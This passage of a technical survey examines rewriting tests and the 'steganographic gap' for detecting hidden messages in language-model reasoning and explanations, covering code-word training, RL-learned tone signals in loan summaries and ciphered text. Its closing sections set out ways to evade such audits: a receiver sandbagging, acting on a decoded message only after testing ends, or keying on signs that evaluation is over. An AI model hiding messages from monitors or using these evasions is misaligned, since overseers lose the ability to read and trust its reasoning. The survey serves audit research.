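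They measured how well a feature kept its score across the four wordings with the intraclass correlation:

reliability = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

A value near 1 means the scores differ because the features differ. A value near 0 means scores for the same feature vary about as much between wordings as scores vary between features.

| Score | Reliability (Pythia) | Reliability (Apertus) | Average with originals (Pythia) | Averages with paraphrases (Pythia) |
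| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulation | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.670 | 0.634 to 0.649 |
| Detection | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.671 | 0.660 to 0.663 |
| Fuzzing | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.563 | 0.563 to 0.567 |
| Purity | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.637 | 0.605 to 0.610 |

Even on simulation and detection, which were reliable, the original descriptions of Pythia's features scored slightly higher than all three sets of paraphrases. For simulation, the difference was 0.021 to 0.036, or 3% to 5% of the score. A rough calculation from the published reliability suggests chance would usually change such an average by about 0.01, so the difference is probably real. Unfamiliar style is an unlikely cause because the same model wrote the originals and the paraphrases. It seems more likely that the paraphrases lost a little content.

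Apertus showed no such gap. Its average simulation score was 0.492 with the original explanations and between 0.482 and 0.501 with the paraphrases. The reader, the paraphraser and the instructions were the same for both models, so a noise floor measured on one set of explanations may not apply to another.

Rewording the descriptions hardly changed the average fuzzing score, but it did change how individual features ranked. The published figures for Pythia imply that two versions of the descriptions typically shared only about 3 of their 10 best-scoring features under fuzzing, compared with 7 under simulation and 9 under detection. When van der Ben and colleagues tracked 20 features from one wording to the next, the features often changed order under all four scores.

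They conclude that fuzzing responds to surface wording and not to meaning. That may be too strong. The average fuzzing score was 0.56, where guessing gives 0.5, and every fuzzing score in their printed examples is 0.50, 0.55 or 0.60. If features' scores barely differ, a few changed judgements will reorder them and lower the measured reliability. The published spread of scores implies that a feature's fuzzing score typically varied by about 0.08 between wordings, on a scale from 0 to 1, and its simulation score by about 0.12, on a scale from −1 to 1. So rewording changed both scores by similar amounts relative to their scales, and simulation looks far more reliable mainly because its scores differ much more between features.

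These figures may also understate the effect of rewording, since a model may be unusually good at recovering the meaning of its own paraphrases. In a smaller test with GPT-4o-mini as the paraphraser, reliability was similar to before for simulation (0.80) and detection (0.87), but purity's was lower, at 0.46 compared with 0.65 for Gemini Flash's paraphrases on Pythia.

Some of the variation in such scores does not come from wording. In another test, the researchers drew five sets of example texts for each feature, generating and scoring a new description each time. For one feature, three of the five descriptions were identical, yet their simulation scores were 0.25, 0.73 and −0.01. The researchers attribute the differences to the texts used for scoring. A rewriting experiment that scored the originals on one set of questions and the rewrites on another could therefore produce a large gap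 even if the rewording had no effect.

### Changes that cancel out

Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024), in *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?*, defined a measure for the kind of instability that an average hides. Paraphrastic consistency is the probability that a model is either right on both or wrong on both of two wordings of the same problem. Suppose a model gets a share θ of the wordings of one problem right. Two wordings picked at random are both right with probability θ² and both wrong with probability (1 − θ)², so averaging over problems gives

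P_C = average of [θ² + (1 − θ)²] = 1 − 2 × average of [θ(1 − θ)]

The average of θ(1 − θ) is also the part of the variance in correctness that comes from wording. Dividing it by the total variance, A(1 − A) for a model with accuracy A, gives the share of the variance due to wording. Three models with the same accuracy can have very different values:

| How the model does across wordings | Accuracy | P_C | Share of variance due to wording |
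| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always right on 80% of problems, always wrong on the rest | 80% | 1.00 | 0% |
| Always right on 60% of problems, right half the time on the rest | 80% | 0.80 | 63% |
| Right 80% of the time on every problem | 80% | 0.68 | 100% |

The consistency of 0.68 in the last row is the lowest value possible at 80% accuracy, so a consistency figure means little unless accuracy is reported next to it.

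To estimate the measure, Srikanth and colleagues collected 7,782 human-written paraphrases for 1,000 reasoning problems and checked them all by hand. In one problem, a woman throws a bowling ball, and the model has to decide whether the news that the ball falls in the gutter makes a strike more or less likely. The paraphrases reword only the news. Every model they tested could have been more consistent. Language models were much more consistent when they had been pretrained on large amounts of text, but further training on the task itself did not help in the same way.

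They reworded the problem, and a rewriting test rewords the explanation, but the measure carries over directly. Let b be the share of questions that the reader gets right with the original explanation and wrong with the rewrite, and let c be the share that go the other way. Then

rewriting gap = b − c

share of answers that became right or wrong = b + c

Suppose that on 1,000 questions the rewrite turns 90 right answers wrong and 80 wrong answers right. The accuracy gap is only 1 point, even though the rewrite changed whether 17% of the answers were correct. Some of the 90 losses could have occurred because the rewrite removed a code, but gains on other questions would offset them.

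An experimenter can look for this by comparing the paraphrases with each other as well as with the original. Between two paraphrases made in the same way, about as many answers should change from right to wrong as from wrong to right, and the total number of changes shows how sensitive the reader is to rewording. If the original carried something the paraphrases lost, replacing it with a paraphrase should change more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

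*Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (Janeiro, Videau and colleagues, 2026) shows how large such opposing changes can be on multiple-choice tests. The researchers used the common method of taking the option to which a model assigns the highest probability as its answer. In their full procedure, ParaEval, they had Claude Opus 4.6 write up to five paraphrases of every option and kept the one to which the tested model assigned the highest probability.

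On the ARC science questions, rewording only the correct option raised accuracy by about 14 points for the English models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, and by about 8 points for the one with 1 billion. (Elsewhere the paper gives the increase as 5 to 8 points.) Rewording only the wrong options lowered accuracy by 12 or 13 points in all three models. Rewording every option mostly cancelled out these effects. The 3-billion-parameter model went from 46.9% to 48.3%, and the smallest model went from 72.3% to 70.5% on an easier set of questions.

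The separate effects overstate what one ordinary paraphrase would do, because choosing the most probable of several wordings for an option nearly always helps that option. But they show that many answers depended on how someone happened to phrase an option. The models tended to give higher probability to short, standard terms, such as "streak test" rather than a description of dragging a mineral's edge across a tile, so a model could choose a wrong answer because it was better phrased.

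Janeiro and colleagues also tested the effect of familiar wording by itself. They trained one small model on English text and another on the same text translated into Spanish and back, which changed the style but kept the content roughly the same. On standard English tests, the model trained on the original text scored 2.3 points higher on the easier ARC questions and 4.4 points higher on HellaSwag, a test of completing short passages. Under ParaEval, the difference was 0.1 points on the ARC questions, and the model trained on the translated text scored 1.3 points higher on HellaSwag.

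A reader trained on one writer's explanations is in a similar position to the first model and could lose several points on a paraphrase for the same reason. These differences are larger than the 1.4 points between Roger's students, though a small model choosing between answer options is rather different from a large one reading or writing an explanation. The results also depend on the scoring method, since a 5.3-point difference between a small English model and a small Spanish model on the easier questions disappeared when the researchers had them write out their answers rather than choose between options.

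### Readers that can do without the explanation

A person who understands an explanation of a model should be better at predicting what the model will do. Researchers call this property simulatability, and many now use a language model in place of the person. But a capable language model may predict well without the explanation.

The readers tested by Poché and colleagues often scored above 70% without an explanation, even though the test was designed to make this hard. The researchers chose texts so that the classifier under study had labelled half of them correctly and half incorrectly. A reader that simply gave the true label every time would therefore agree with the classifier only 50% of the time. To reach 70%, even a reader that agreed with the classifier on every text it had got right must also have predicted at least 40% of its mistakes:

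0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7

The reader had seen no explanation and no example of the classifier's behaviour. Presumably the texts that misled the classifier often misled the reader in the same way. A high score is therefore weak evidence that the reader has learned anything about the classifier, even in a test built to exclude the obvious shortcut.

On film reviews, the readers still took the shortcut of judging the sentiment themselves. Given only the class names, all four gave the true sentiment more than 90% of the time, and their agreement with the classifier stayed between 45% and 53% whatever the prompt contained. Telling a reader to reproduce the classifier's output, even where the two disagreed, generally made the scores worse.

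The researchers tried three kinds of explanation: concepts the classifier appeared to use, words that had influenced it, and short written rationales. When a prompt included worked examples, they gave the baseline the same examples, so that only the explanation differed. For three of the four readers, concepts raised the score by one to three points, and the other kinds raised it by less or not at all. For the fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, every kind of explanation lowered the average score.

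The benefit is so small that even a rewrite that destroyed everything useful in the explanation would lower the reader's score by only one to three points, about as much as harmless rewording did in the other studies. Poché and colleagues found the clearest benefits when the classes were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance, because the reader then needed more help.

The predictions changed more than the scores did. Between any two types of prompt, 10% to 23% of the predictions differed. The explanations could have helped with some texts and misled the reader on others. But adding any text to a prompt can change some answers, so the changes don't prove that the reader used the content. One way to test this is to give the reader an explanation of something else. If it changes as many answers as the right explanation and the reader scores no worse, the reader probably isn't using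 the content.

Tests with a large benefit are easier to interpret. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, had three models answer questions about Wikipedia passages. GPT-5-mini then predicted each model's answer to another question about the same passage, with and without an explanation of its first answer. These are the gains in exactly correct predictions over 1,204 pairs of questions:

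| Explanation | Gain (points) |
| --- | --- |
| Step-by-step reasoning written before the answer | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| Short justification written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Most influential sentence, quoted in a fixed template | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Most influential words, quoted in a fixed template | −1.1 to 0.6 |
| Influential parts of the passage, restated fluently by GPT-4o-mini | 1.7 to 2.4 |

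Step-by-step reasoning helps a reader enough that a rewriting test can measure a loss. If the reasoning adds 20 points, a paraphrase that removes a tenth of the benefit lowers the score by 2 points. One that removes half lowers it by 10, much more than harmless rewording has so far.

For the bottom row of the table, Hong and Roth told GPT-4o-mini to rewrite the selected evidence as one concise, fluent sentence and to add nothing. Rewriting removed between 78% and 90% of the benefit if GPT-4o-mini worked from the same sentences as the template did. That comparison is uncertain because they also built templates from single words and from mixtures of words and sentences, which helped much less. Nobody had hidden anything in the template, so a code can't explain the loss. GPT-5-mini already had the passage, and the template showed it which sentence mattered. A fluent restatement could easily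 make that less clear. Someone who saw only the drop from 16.9 points to 1.7 might wrongly suspect a hidden signal in the quoted text.

A large benefit also doesn't mean that the reader has learned how the explained model works. Hong and Roth gave GPT-5-mini one model's reasoning and asked it to predict a different model. Llama-3-8B's reasoning raised accuracy by 24.0 points for predictions about Llama itself, and by an average of 18.2 points for predictions about the other two models. So about three quarters of the benefit apparently came from help with the passage and the questions, which any competent model could have supplied.

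In one published example, GPT-5-mini had to predict how a model would reply when asked the founding date of the Office of Eastern Medicine. Without the model's reasoning, it guessed 1890. The reasoning nearly stated the answer by pointing out that the passage mentioned only an Office of Western Medicine, and GPT-5-mini then correctly predicted that the model would decline to answer. In another example, the reasoning turned a correct prediction into a wrong one, so the total gain from the reasoning is again net of some predictions that it made worse.

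### Labels that survive rewording

An experimenter can stop a reader from relying on prior knowledge of a task by hiding the class names. In a second set of experiments, Poché and colleagues replaced names such as "dentist" and "surgeon" with "Class_0" and "Class_1". A reader could then do better than guessing only by inferring what each class stood for from the examples and explanations.

They then added a deliberately useless kind of explanation that only named the class. With the class names visible, it linked the label "surgeon" to the concept "surgeon" and scored within 0.002 of having no explanation, on a scale from 0 to 1. With the names hidden, it linked Class_0 to the concept "surgeon" and scored 0.138 above the baseline without an explanation and 0.022 above the best of the six real concept methods. The reader could now match the hidden labels to the classes and sort the texts itself,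 as before, even though the explanation contained no information about how the classifier made its decisions.

This is label leakage, and rewriting won't remove it. A paraphrase of "Class_0 involves surgeons" might read "Class_0 is about doctors who operate", which gives away the class just as well. A canonical form would still have "surgeon" in the slot for the concept. Poché and colleagues point out that hiding the class names inside the explanations wouldn't fully solve the problem either, because synonyms and related words would still reveal them. Pal and colleagues faced a similar difficulty when they removed statements of the answer from reasoning, since the last step of a calculation can reveal the result without stating it.

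A leaked label has the same effect on a rewriting test as an answer stated outright. An attentive person would see the leak, so it isn't a human-invisible feature, but it can hide a reader's reliance on one. Suppose an explanation states the answer in its last sentence and also encodes it in its headings. A paraphrase removes the code but keeps the stated answer, so the reader does as well as before, even if it had been relying on the code.

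Hase and colleagues proposed a way to adjust for leakage in 2020, called leakage-adjusted simulatability. For each question, the reader tries to predict the model's answer from the input alone, from the explanation alone, and from both together. If it succeeds from the explanation alone, the explanation counts as leaking. The benefit of adding the explanation to the input is then worked out separately for the leaking and the non-leaking explanations, and the two results count equally:

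adjusted score = (benefit for leaking explanations + benefit for non-leaking explanations) / 2

Here are two invented methods of explanation, each tried on 100 questions:

| | Leaking explanations | Benefit when leaking | Benefit when not leaking | Overall benefit | Adjusted score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Method A | 80 | 50 points | 0 points | 40 points | 25 points |
| Method B | 20 | 50 points | 20 points | 26 points | 35 points |

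Method A looks better overall because its explanations reveal the answer so often, but the ones that don't reveal it are no help. After the adjustment, Method B ranks higher because its explanations help even when they don't reveal the answer by themselves.

The same split is useful for a rewriting test. Among leaking explanations, an unchanged score is little evidence about the effect of wording, since the leaked answer may be all the reader needs. Among the others, the reader has to combine the explanation with the input, so a rewriting gap is more informative. The split is never exact, because a reader that guesses between two classes will be right half the time, which puts many harmless explanations in the leaking group. A good explanation may also make the answer obvious just by describing the reasoning well.

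The adjustment would also miss the leak that Poché and colleagues demonstrated. Their explanations describe the classifier in general, not the specific text the reader has to classify. Knowing that Class_0 means "surgeon" doesn't help a reader that can't see the text, so it could only guess, and nearly all its successes would be luck. Comparing each method with an explanation that only names the class, as they recommend, catches this problem directly, because a method that can't beat that explanation may only be revealing the labels.

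The adjustment also doesn't distinguish an answer stated openly from one hidden in the wording, since the reader can get either from the explanation alone. Paraphrasing the explanation can help separate the two. If the reader can still get the answer from the paraphrase alone, the answer was probably in the content. If it no longer can, and the paraphrase kept the content, the answer may have been in the wording. In the loan experiment by Anwar and colleagues, the reader saw only the summary, so all six of their codes would count as leaks. The favourable or unfavourable slant survived even thorough paraphrasing, so this test would not distinguish the slanted summaries from summaries that openly recommended a decision.

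## Comparing a reader that can decode a text with one that cannot

Paraphrasing can't expose a signal like the slant in the loan summaries, so Anwar and colleagues propose giving the unaltered text to two similar readers, one that may be able to decode the signal and one that can't. They then compare how much the text helps each reader.

This method doesn't require anyone to check whether a rewrite kept the meaning. But the two readers need to be equally good at everything except decoding, and a mismatch can cause a false alarm or hide a real code. The published experiments also compared only models with other models, so they don't show how much a person would have missed.

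### Usable information

The method needs a measure of how much a particular reader can get from a text. In Shannon's information theory, an encrypted message can contain a lot of information about an enemy's plans even if nobody can read it without the key. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) uses this example to argue for a measure that accounts for the reader's limits. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes a similar point about models' internal representations, which can encode something in such a complicated form that a limited reader can use little of it.

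Suppose a reader sees a question X and has to predict the answer Y, either with or without a text Z. It assigns a probability to each possible answer, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the right one. For a class V of readers, such as all the ways of prompting one model, the usable information in the text is

I_V = lowest average loss from X alone − lowest average loss from X and Z

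where each term uses the best reader in the class. If the best reader can only give yes and no 50% each, its loss is 1 bit. If the text lets it give the right answer 80% every time, the loss falls to 0.32 bits, so the text provides 0.68 bits of usable information. An encrypted version that left the reader at 50% would provide none.

*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that the value can be negative on a single question. A text that misled the reader into giving the right answer a probability of only 20% would raise the loss to 2.32 bits, 1.32 bits more than with no text. The average for the whole class can't be negative, because the definition requires the class to include readers that ignore the text.

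Decrypting a message adds usable information but no Shannon information. Under certain restrictions, the measure of usable information becomes R², a standard statistic with the same form as the fraction of variance explained that is used in the activation experiments.

For language models, Anwar and colleagues replace the loss with any score that suits the task, because probabilities from different models are hard to compare and depend on style. People who supervise models also usually care about something else, such as accuracy. If the score is accuracy, usable information is the benefit A1 − A0 from the basic measurement, for the best reader in the class.

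### The steganographic gap

Anwar and colleagues call the reader that may know a code the receiver, and the trusted reader that doesn't know it the sentinel. If the text provides usable information I_rec to the receiver and I_sen to the sentinel, then

steganographic gap = I_rec − I_sen

normalised gap = (I_rec − I_sen) / I_rec = 1 − I_sen / I_rec

In one of the coin-flip experiments, a text raised the receiver's accuracy by 52 percentage points and the sentinel's by 37. The gap is 15 points, and the normalised gap is 1 − 37/52 = 0.29, meaning that the sentinel's gain was 29% smaller than the receiver's.

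If both readers are equally accurate without the text, the gap is the difference between their accuracies with it. If they aren't, the reader that starts with lower accuracy has more room to improve, which can make the gap misleading.

Older methods of detecting steganography compare a suspicious text with text of the same kind that has no hidden message. This is hard to do with a model's reasoning, because nobody has a sample known to be free of hidden messages. A good code may also leave no statistical trace. The steganographic gap avoids both problems by measuring what readers do with the text, since a hidden message that is useful to the receiver should affect its answers.

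The older approach is a special case of the new one. Suppose the question is whether a text contains a hidden message, half of the texts do, and the receiver always knows. The receiver's benefit over guessing is then 1/2. An ideal statistician acting as the sentinel would be right with probability (1 + TV)/2, where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if coded and innocent texts have identical distributions and 1 if the distributions don't overlap. Its benefit is TV/2, so

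normalised gap = 1 − (TV/2) / (1/2) = 1 − TV

A code that leaves no statistical trace therefore has the largest possible normalised gap.

To estimate the gap, Anwar and colleagues usually sampled five pieces of reasoning per question and ten answers per piece. Both readers had to answer without reasoning first. The researchers counted a text's usable information as zero if it made a reader less accurate, since the reader could have ignored the text.

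### Enciphered words and a weaker sentinel

The first experiment used texts in which the amount of hidden content was known. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct wrote out its reasoning on school maths problems from the GSM8K benchmark. Anwar and colleagues wrote all the numbers as words and enciphered a random share of the words by replacing each letter with another. The receiver, also Qwen2.5-14B, saw the original reasoning, and the sentinel saw the enciphered version. The sentinel was either the same 14-billion-parameter model or a 3-billion-parameter one.

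| Share of words enciphered | Accuracy of 14B sentinel | Gap (points) | Accuracy of 3B sentinel | Gap (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 91.7% | −1.0 | 92.7% | −19.1 |
| 20% | 88.1% | 2.7 | 79.0% | −5.5 |
| 50% | 67.3% | 23.9 | 49.0% | 24.6 |
| 80% | 39.2% | 51.6 | 21.6% | 51.9 |
| 100% | 27.6% | 59.2 | 14.3% | 58.9 |

With the 14B sentinel, the gap started near zero and grew smoothly as the cipher covered more of the text. It also did so on coin-flip puzzles and on MMLU-Pro, a harder set of exam questions, but at different rates. With half the words enciphered, the sentinel lost 20% of the benefit on the coin-flip puzzles, 41% on GSM8K and 55% on MMLU-Pro. The share of a text that a reader can't read therefore poorly predicts how much of the benefit the reader loses.

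This experiment doesn't quite test the definition, because the two readers saw different texts. When the same model plays both roles, the result is a rewriting gap, where the rewrite is a cipher. The experiment shows that the measure responds to a known difference in what the readers can use, but not that it works when both readers see the same text.

A difference in ability between the readers can produce a gap even when nothing is hidden from either. Without any reasoning to read, the smaller sentinel got 15% of the GSM8K problems right, compared with 32% for the receiver. With the original reasoning, both got over 90%. The text therefore helped the smaller model more, and the gap was −19 points.

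That head start could hide a real code. With 20% of the words enciphered, the sentinel's accuracy was 12 points below the receiver's, but the gap was negative, so an auditor who looked only for a positive gap would have missed the cipher. It helps to compare accuracies as well as gains, and to choose a task on which both readers are equally accurate without the text. On the coin-flip puzzles, both sizes of model could do little better than guess without the text, and the smaller sentinel never produced a negative gap.

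### Models that learned different code words

In the second experiment, both readers saw the same text. Each puzzle gives the starting side of a coin and says whether each later flip lands on the same side or the other one. Anwar and colleagues trained three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to work out the final side. The first could reason in ordinary words. They gave the second two code words, "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails, and penalised it for using "heads" and "tails". The third had two more code words, "East" for heads and "West" for tails.

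| Receiver, which wrote the text | Sentinel | I_rec | I_sen | Normalised gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four code words | No code words | 0.52 | about 0.04 | 0.92 |
| Four code words | Two code words | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Two code words | No code words | 0.50 | about 0.15 | 0.70 |
| Two code words | Two code words | 0.50 | 0.48 | about 0 |
| No code words | No code words | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.01 |

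(The two approximate values for the sentinel follow from the other figures in their rows.)

Matched models show almost no gap, as expected. The method therefore cannot detect a code when the sentinel is a copy of the receiver, because both can decode the text. The sentinel must be similar to the receiver but must not have had the training that taught the code.

The gaps of 0.29 and 0.70 are harder to explain by counting code words, since the sentinel was missing two in both cases. The sentinel that already knew "Sun" and "Moon" could use them to work out the others. For example, one text says that the coin shows "Moon" and then lands on the same side, "West", so a reader that understands "Moon" can infer that "West" also means tails. The sentinel with no code words had no known word from which to infer the others. Anwar and colleagues conclude that an auditor has to measure how much a sentinel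 understands and can't infer it from the overlap in vocabulary.

A further experiment makes it unlikely that the gap of 0.92 arose because the sentinel was bad at reading any reasoning about coins. This was a possible explanation because the sentinel gained only 0.34 from plain text written by an identical model. Anwar and colleagues trained a paraphraser on the texts with four code words, rewarding it for reducing the gap and penalising it when the receiver stopped getting the right answer. The paraphraser learned to replace the code words with "Heads" and "Tails".

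The sentinel's benefit then rose from 0.04 to 0.48, while the receiver's stayed at 0.51. So the sentinel could use the reasoning once it was in plain English. A paraphraser trained without the reward for reducing the gap left the code words in place, and the normalised gap stayed at 0.91.

### One text and two questions

Whether a text hides anything also depends on what readers are asked to find in it. Anwar and colleagues reused the enciphered maths reasoning but this time left the numerals unenciphered. They inserted a sentence at the start of about half the texts suggesting that the model knew it was being tested, such as "I am in evaluation mode". They asked the readers either to solve the maths problem or to say whether the reasoning mentioned evaluation or testing.

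These are the results on GSM8K with every word enciphered for the sentinel:

| Question | Receiver's accuracy | Sentinel's accuracy | Gap (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What is the answer to the problem? | 90.6% | 90.0% | 0.7 |
| Does the reasoning mention being tested? | 95.2% | 50.4% | 44.8 |

The sentinel could apparently find the answer to the maths question among the numbers, so losing the words hardly mattered, but it was guessing on the other question. An auditor who asked only about the maths would have concluded that the sentinel understood the text well enough, and would have missed a sentence that is very important for judging the model's behaviour.

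The maths result also shows that a small part of a text can matter a lot. When Anwar and colleagues wrote the numbers as words before enciphering them, the gap on the same question was 59 points.

### Tone in the loan summaries

In the most realistic test, a model learned through reinforcement learning to put a signal into loan summaries. The setting comes from *MONA* (2025), which proposes a training method that keeps models from learning to cheat over several steps. As with the planted codes, the model decides on each loan from the summary alone, and the finances predict only about 70% of the decisions. Here, though, Welsh applicants were always accepted in the training data and English ones were always rejected.

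Anwar and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B, which did not learn to signal nationality on its own. They therefore trained it for 1,000 steps to write good summaries, to use a positive tone for Welsh applicants and a negative tone for English ones, and to avoid mentioning nationality. A larger model judged the summaries on all three criteria. They then trained Qwen for another 2,000 steps on the loan task. By the end it made the right decision about 90% of the time, well above the accuracy possible from the finances alone, so its summaries must have carried other information about the decision.

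The trained model was the receiver, and the original Qwen2.5-7B was the sentinel. Both also saw the application with the nationality removed.

| Question | Receiver's accuracy | Sentinel's accuracy | I_rec | I_sen | Normalised gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What is the loan decision? | 88% | 88% | 0.11 | about 0.22 | −1.00 |
| What is the applicant's nationality? | 44% | 46% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

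Neither question showed a positive gap. The original model did as well as the trained one on the loan decision, apparently because it could also tell that a negative summary meant a rejection. Anwar and colleagues therefore classify the tone as an open signal, available to any capable model, and not as steganography.

The normalised gap of −1.00 looks dramatic but comes from the starting points. The figures imply that, without the summary, the trained model already got about 77% of the decisions right and the original one about 66%. Both then reached 88%, so the original model gained twice as much. (The 77% is more than the finances alone should allow, which may mean that the application contained another clue.)

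The nationality result is odder. In these data, the decision reveals the nationality, so a reader that predicted the decision correctly 88% of the time could have named the nationality equally often by answering "Welsh" whenever it predicted an acceptance. Neither model managed that, even though the summaries contained the information and the trained model had learned to vary its tone by nationality. Anwar and colleagues suggest that a model may be better at encoding information than at decoding it. A result of zero can therefore mean that both readers missed a connection that a better-informed reader would make easily.

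A model may also use an open signal only early in training. According to Anwar and colleagues, the model in the original experiment began with tone and, after much more training, moved to a private code that gave it an advantage over an untrained model. Their own training became unstable before it reached that point. *MONA* includes a check that would work at either stage, changing only the applicant's nationality to see whether the outcome changes. This check doesn't require a second reader, but someone first has to suspect that nationality affects the outcome.

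The claim that any capable model can read the tone also seems too strong. One of the planted codes, a slant on education and job history, is much the same kind of signal, yet the receiver scored 100% on it and the sentinel only 72%. That sentinel had learned from 1,500 ordinary summaries in which the finances were the best guide, so it probably kept relying on the finances when the tone conflicted with them. The experiments used different models, and the planted slant covered less of the summary, which may also have mattered. Still, a slant that one sentinel can use may be of little help to another.

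All six planted codes produced a positive gap, between 27 and 52 points, including the two that survived thorough paraphrasing. Detecting those two is the clearest advantage over rewriting, since a sentinel can fail to use a signal that every faithful paraphrase has to keep.

### People as the second reader

A loan officer would probably have noticed the tone of the summaries. If a summary dwelt on an applicant's weaknesses, she would expect a rejection. The tone is therefore not a human-invisible feature for predicting the decision.

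She would be much less likely to work out the applicant's nationality. The tone of a negative summary may make the decision obvious to her, but a single summary gives her no reason to think that nationality made it negative. To detect discrimination, she would need to see many summaries alongside the applicants' nationalities, or compare two applications that differed only in nationality.

Anwar and colleagues suggest using people as the sentinel when the aim is to keep a model's reasoning understandable to its human overseers. The gap would then measure useful information that the model can get from the text but people can't. It would still depend on the choice of sentinel, but there would be a clear reason for that choice. They add that a model with roughly human comprehension could replace people. They report no experiment testing how well the idea works.

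A model is a risky substitute for a person as the reader that cannot decode the text. The sentinel that solved maths problems from enciphered reasoning got almost the full benefit of a text that looks like nonsense, and the gibberish prompts that Melamed and colleagues found using one model also worked on others. If two models can both use a feature that people can't see, the gap between them will be zero, however much both depend on it. Matching a model's overall score to a person's wouldn't prevent this, since the model and the person could reach the same score by using different parts of the text.

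Using real people brings back the problem of unequal ability. Suppose an explanation raises a model's accuracy from 50% to 80% and people's accuracy from 55% to 75%. The model gains 30 points and people gain 20, a difference of 10 points. Some of this difference could come from a feature that people can't see, but the model might also be better at arithmetic, know more about the subject, or read a long text more thoroughly.

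One way to allow for this is to run the same comparison on explanations known to hide nothing. If the model's advantage on those is 8 points, then

gap on suspect texts − gap on plain texts = 10 − 8 = 2 points

and most of the original gap had an ordinary cause. The plain texts would need to be similar in length and difficulty, and the people would need enough time to use what they understood. Researchers would also have to test people on the task itself, since ratings of clarity would not be enough.

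### What can make the gap misleading

An auditor who asks the wrong question can get a gap of zero, as happened with the sentence about evaluation. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that this is a serious shortcoming. They recommend testing a range of questions based on specific dangers, much as security testers try a list of known attacks. They also suggest developing versions that don't need a specific question, for instance by asking both readers to fill in missing parts of the text or by looking for systematic differences in what they write after reading it. These versions would need careful controls, because such differences could also come from the readers' style.

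A simple construction proves that no finite list of questions can detect every hidden message. The sender encrypts a random bit unrelated to any answer on the list. Decoding the bit doesn't help the receiver answer those questions, so the gap between the receiver and the sentinel is zero on each one. But if they were asked for the bit itself, the receiver would always be right and the sentinel would be right half the time, a gap of 50 percentage points.

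The proof is less worrying than it sounds, because a message that goes undetected by the whole list is useless for every task on it. A watermark identifying which company's model wrote a text would go undetected, and usually nobody would mind. Adding questions can only reduce the number of undetected messages. The danger is that a message could have a harmful use that nobody thought to include.

The readers also need the same surroundings in the test as in real use. Suppose the right answer is yes or no, and a light is red or green at random. The sender encrypts the right answer when the light is green and the opposite answer when it is red. A receiver that decodes the message without seeing the light learns nothing from it about the right answer, so the test shows no gap. Once the receiver can see the light, it is right every time. If the sentinel gets 70% right from the readable text, the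 gap rises from zero to 30 points. In practice, the light could be any sign that a test is over, such as access to a live website.

The choice of sentinel can cause errors in both directions. A weak sentinel can hide a code by gaining more from the readable part of the text, as the 3B model did. A weak sentinel can also create a gap where no code exists. Anwar and colleagues give the example of a text that reports the answer, which is 0 or 1, with random noise added. A receiver that guesses 1 whenever the reported number is above one half is right 69% of the time. A sentinel that always guesses 1 is right 50% of the time, so the gap is 19 points.

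They reply that such a result correctly shows that the sentinel is unsuitable, since it can't match the receiver even on open content. That is fair, but an auditor can't tell from the gap alone whether she has found a code or a bad sentinel. More usefully, they suggest trying several sentinels of different ability. A gap that remains with the strongest is better evidence of a code. Even that gap wouldn't show that anyone meant to hide something, because a habit the receiver happened to learn could have the same effect.

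Both readers may also be capable of more than the test brings out. The measured gap is too large if the sentinel underperforms and too small if the receiver does. With the coded headings, asking the sentinel to restate each summary first reduced the gap from 52 points to 35. On the coin-flip puzzles with two code words, giving the sentinel more room to reason also reduced the gap, and it more often worked out what "Sun" and "Moon" meant. The extra room could also have let it solve the puzzles from scratch, though its instructions forbade that. Anwar and colleagues suggest taking the best of several attempts or fine-tuning the readers. Fine-tuning needs care, since training on ordinary summaries may have led one sentinel to discount the tone.

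A receiver might also underperform on purpose. If it performed as if the text didn't help, an auditor would probably notice, because the same model normally benefits from its own reasoning. To avoid detection, it would have to do about as well as the sentinel. Anwar and colleagues argue that auditors can make this difficult by keeping the sentinel's identity secret or using several sentinels. Their argument is most convincing when the gap is large. In the coin-flip experiment, the receiver would have had to hide a benefit of about 50 points. Hiding a benefit of 3 or 4 points would take only a few deliberate mistakes, which could easily pass for chance.

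Anwar and colleagues call delayed effects the test's main weakness for security, and they have less of an answer to it than to the other weaknesses. The test measures what a reader does soon after it receives the text. A receiver could decode a message, answer every test question as the sentinel would, and act on the message weeks later. More questions or better sentinels would help only if the test also recreated the conditions under which the receiver would act.

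## Upper and lower bounds on what the wording could carry

The experiments so far measure what particular models do with particular texts. Information theory can estimate in advance how much information the wording of an explanation could carry to any reader. That amount is rarely small enough to rule out an effect on the answer and make a rewriting test unnecessary. The writer of a 200-token text can easily have enough freedom to hide 100 bits, and one bit settles a yes-or-no question. The theory also gives a minimum for how much information a rewrite destroys, but this minimum applies only to an ideal reader, and only if the rewriter copies none of the original's form.

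### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. A choice among eight equally likely synonyms has 3 bits, since three yes-or-no questions are enough to identify the word. Uneven odds reduce the entropy. For two options with probabilities p and 1 − p, it is

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

so a writer who uses "raised" 90% of the time and "increased" the other 10% leaves only 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the word.

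Mutual information is the amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let X be the question, Y the target the reader has to predict, and Z the text of the explanation. For someone who already has the question, the text adds this much information about the target:

I(Z;Y|X) = H(Y|X) − H(Y|X,Z)

Here H is entropy and the vertical bar means "given". The definition assumes an ideal reader, who knows exactly how the writer chooses words and can carry out any calculation.

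### Separating the wording from the meaning

Let M be the meaning of the text. If a text has only one meaning in its context, anyone who has the text and the question also has M. The information then splits into two parts:

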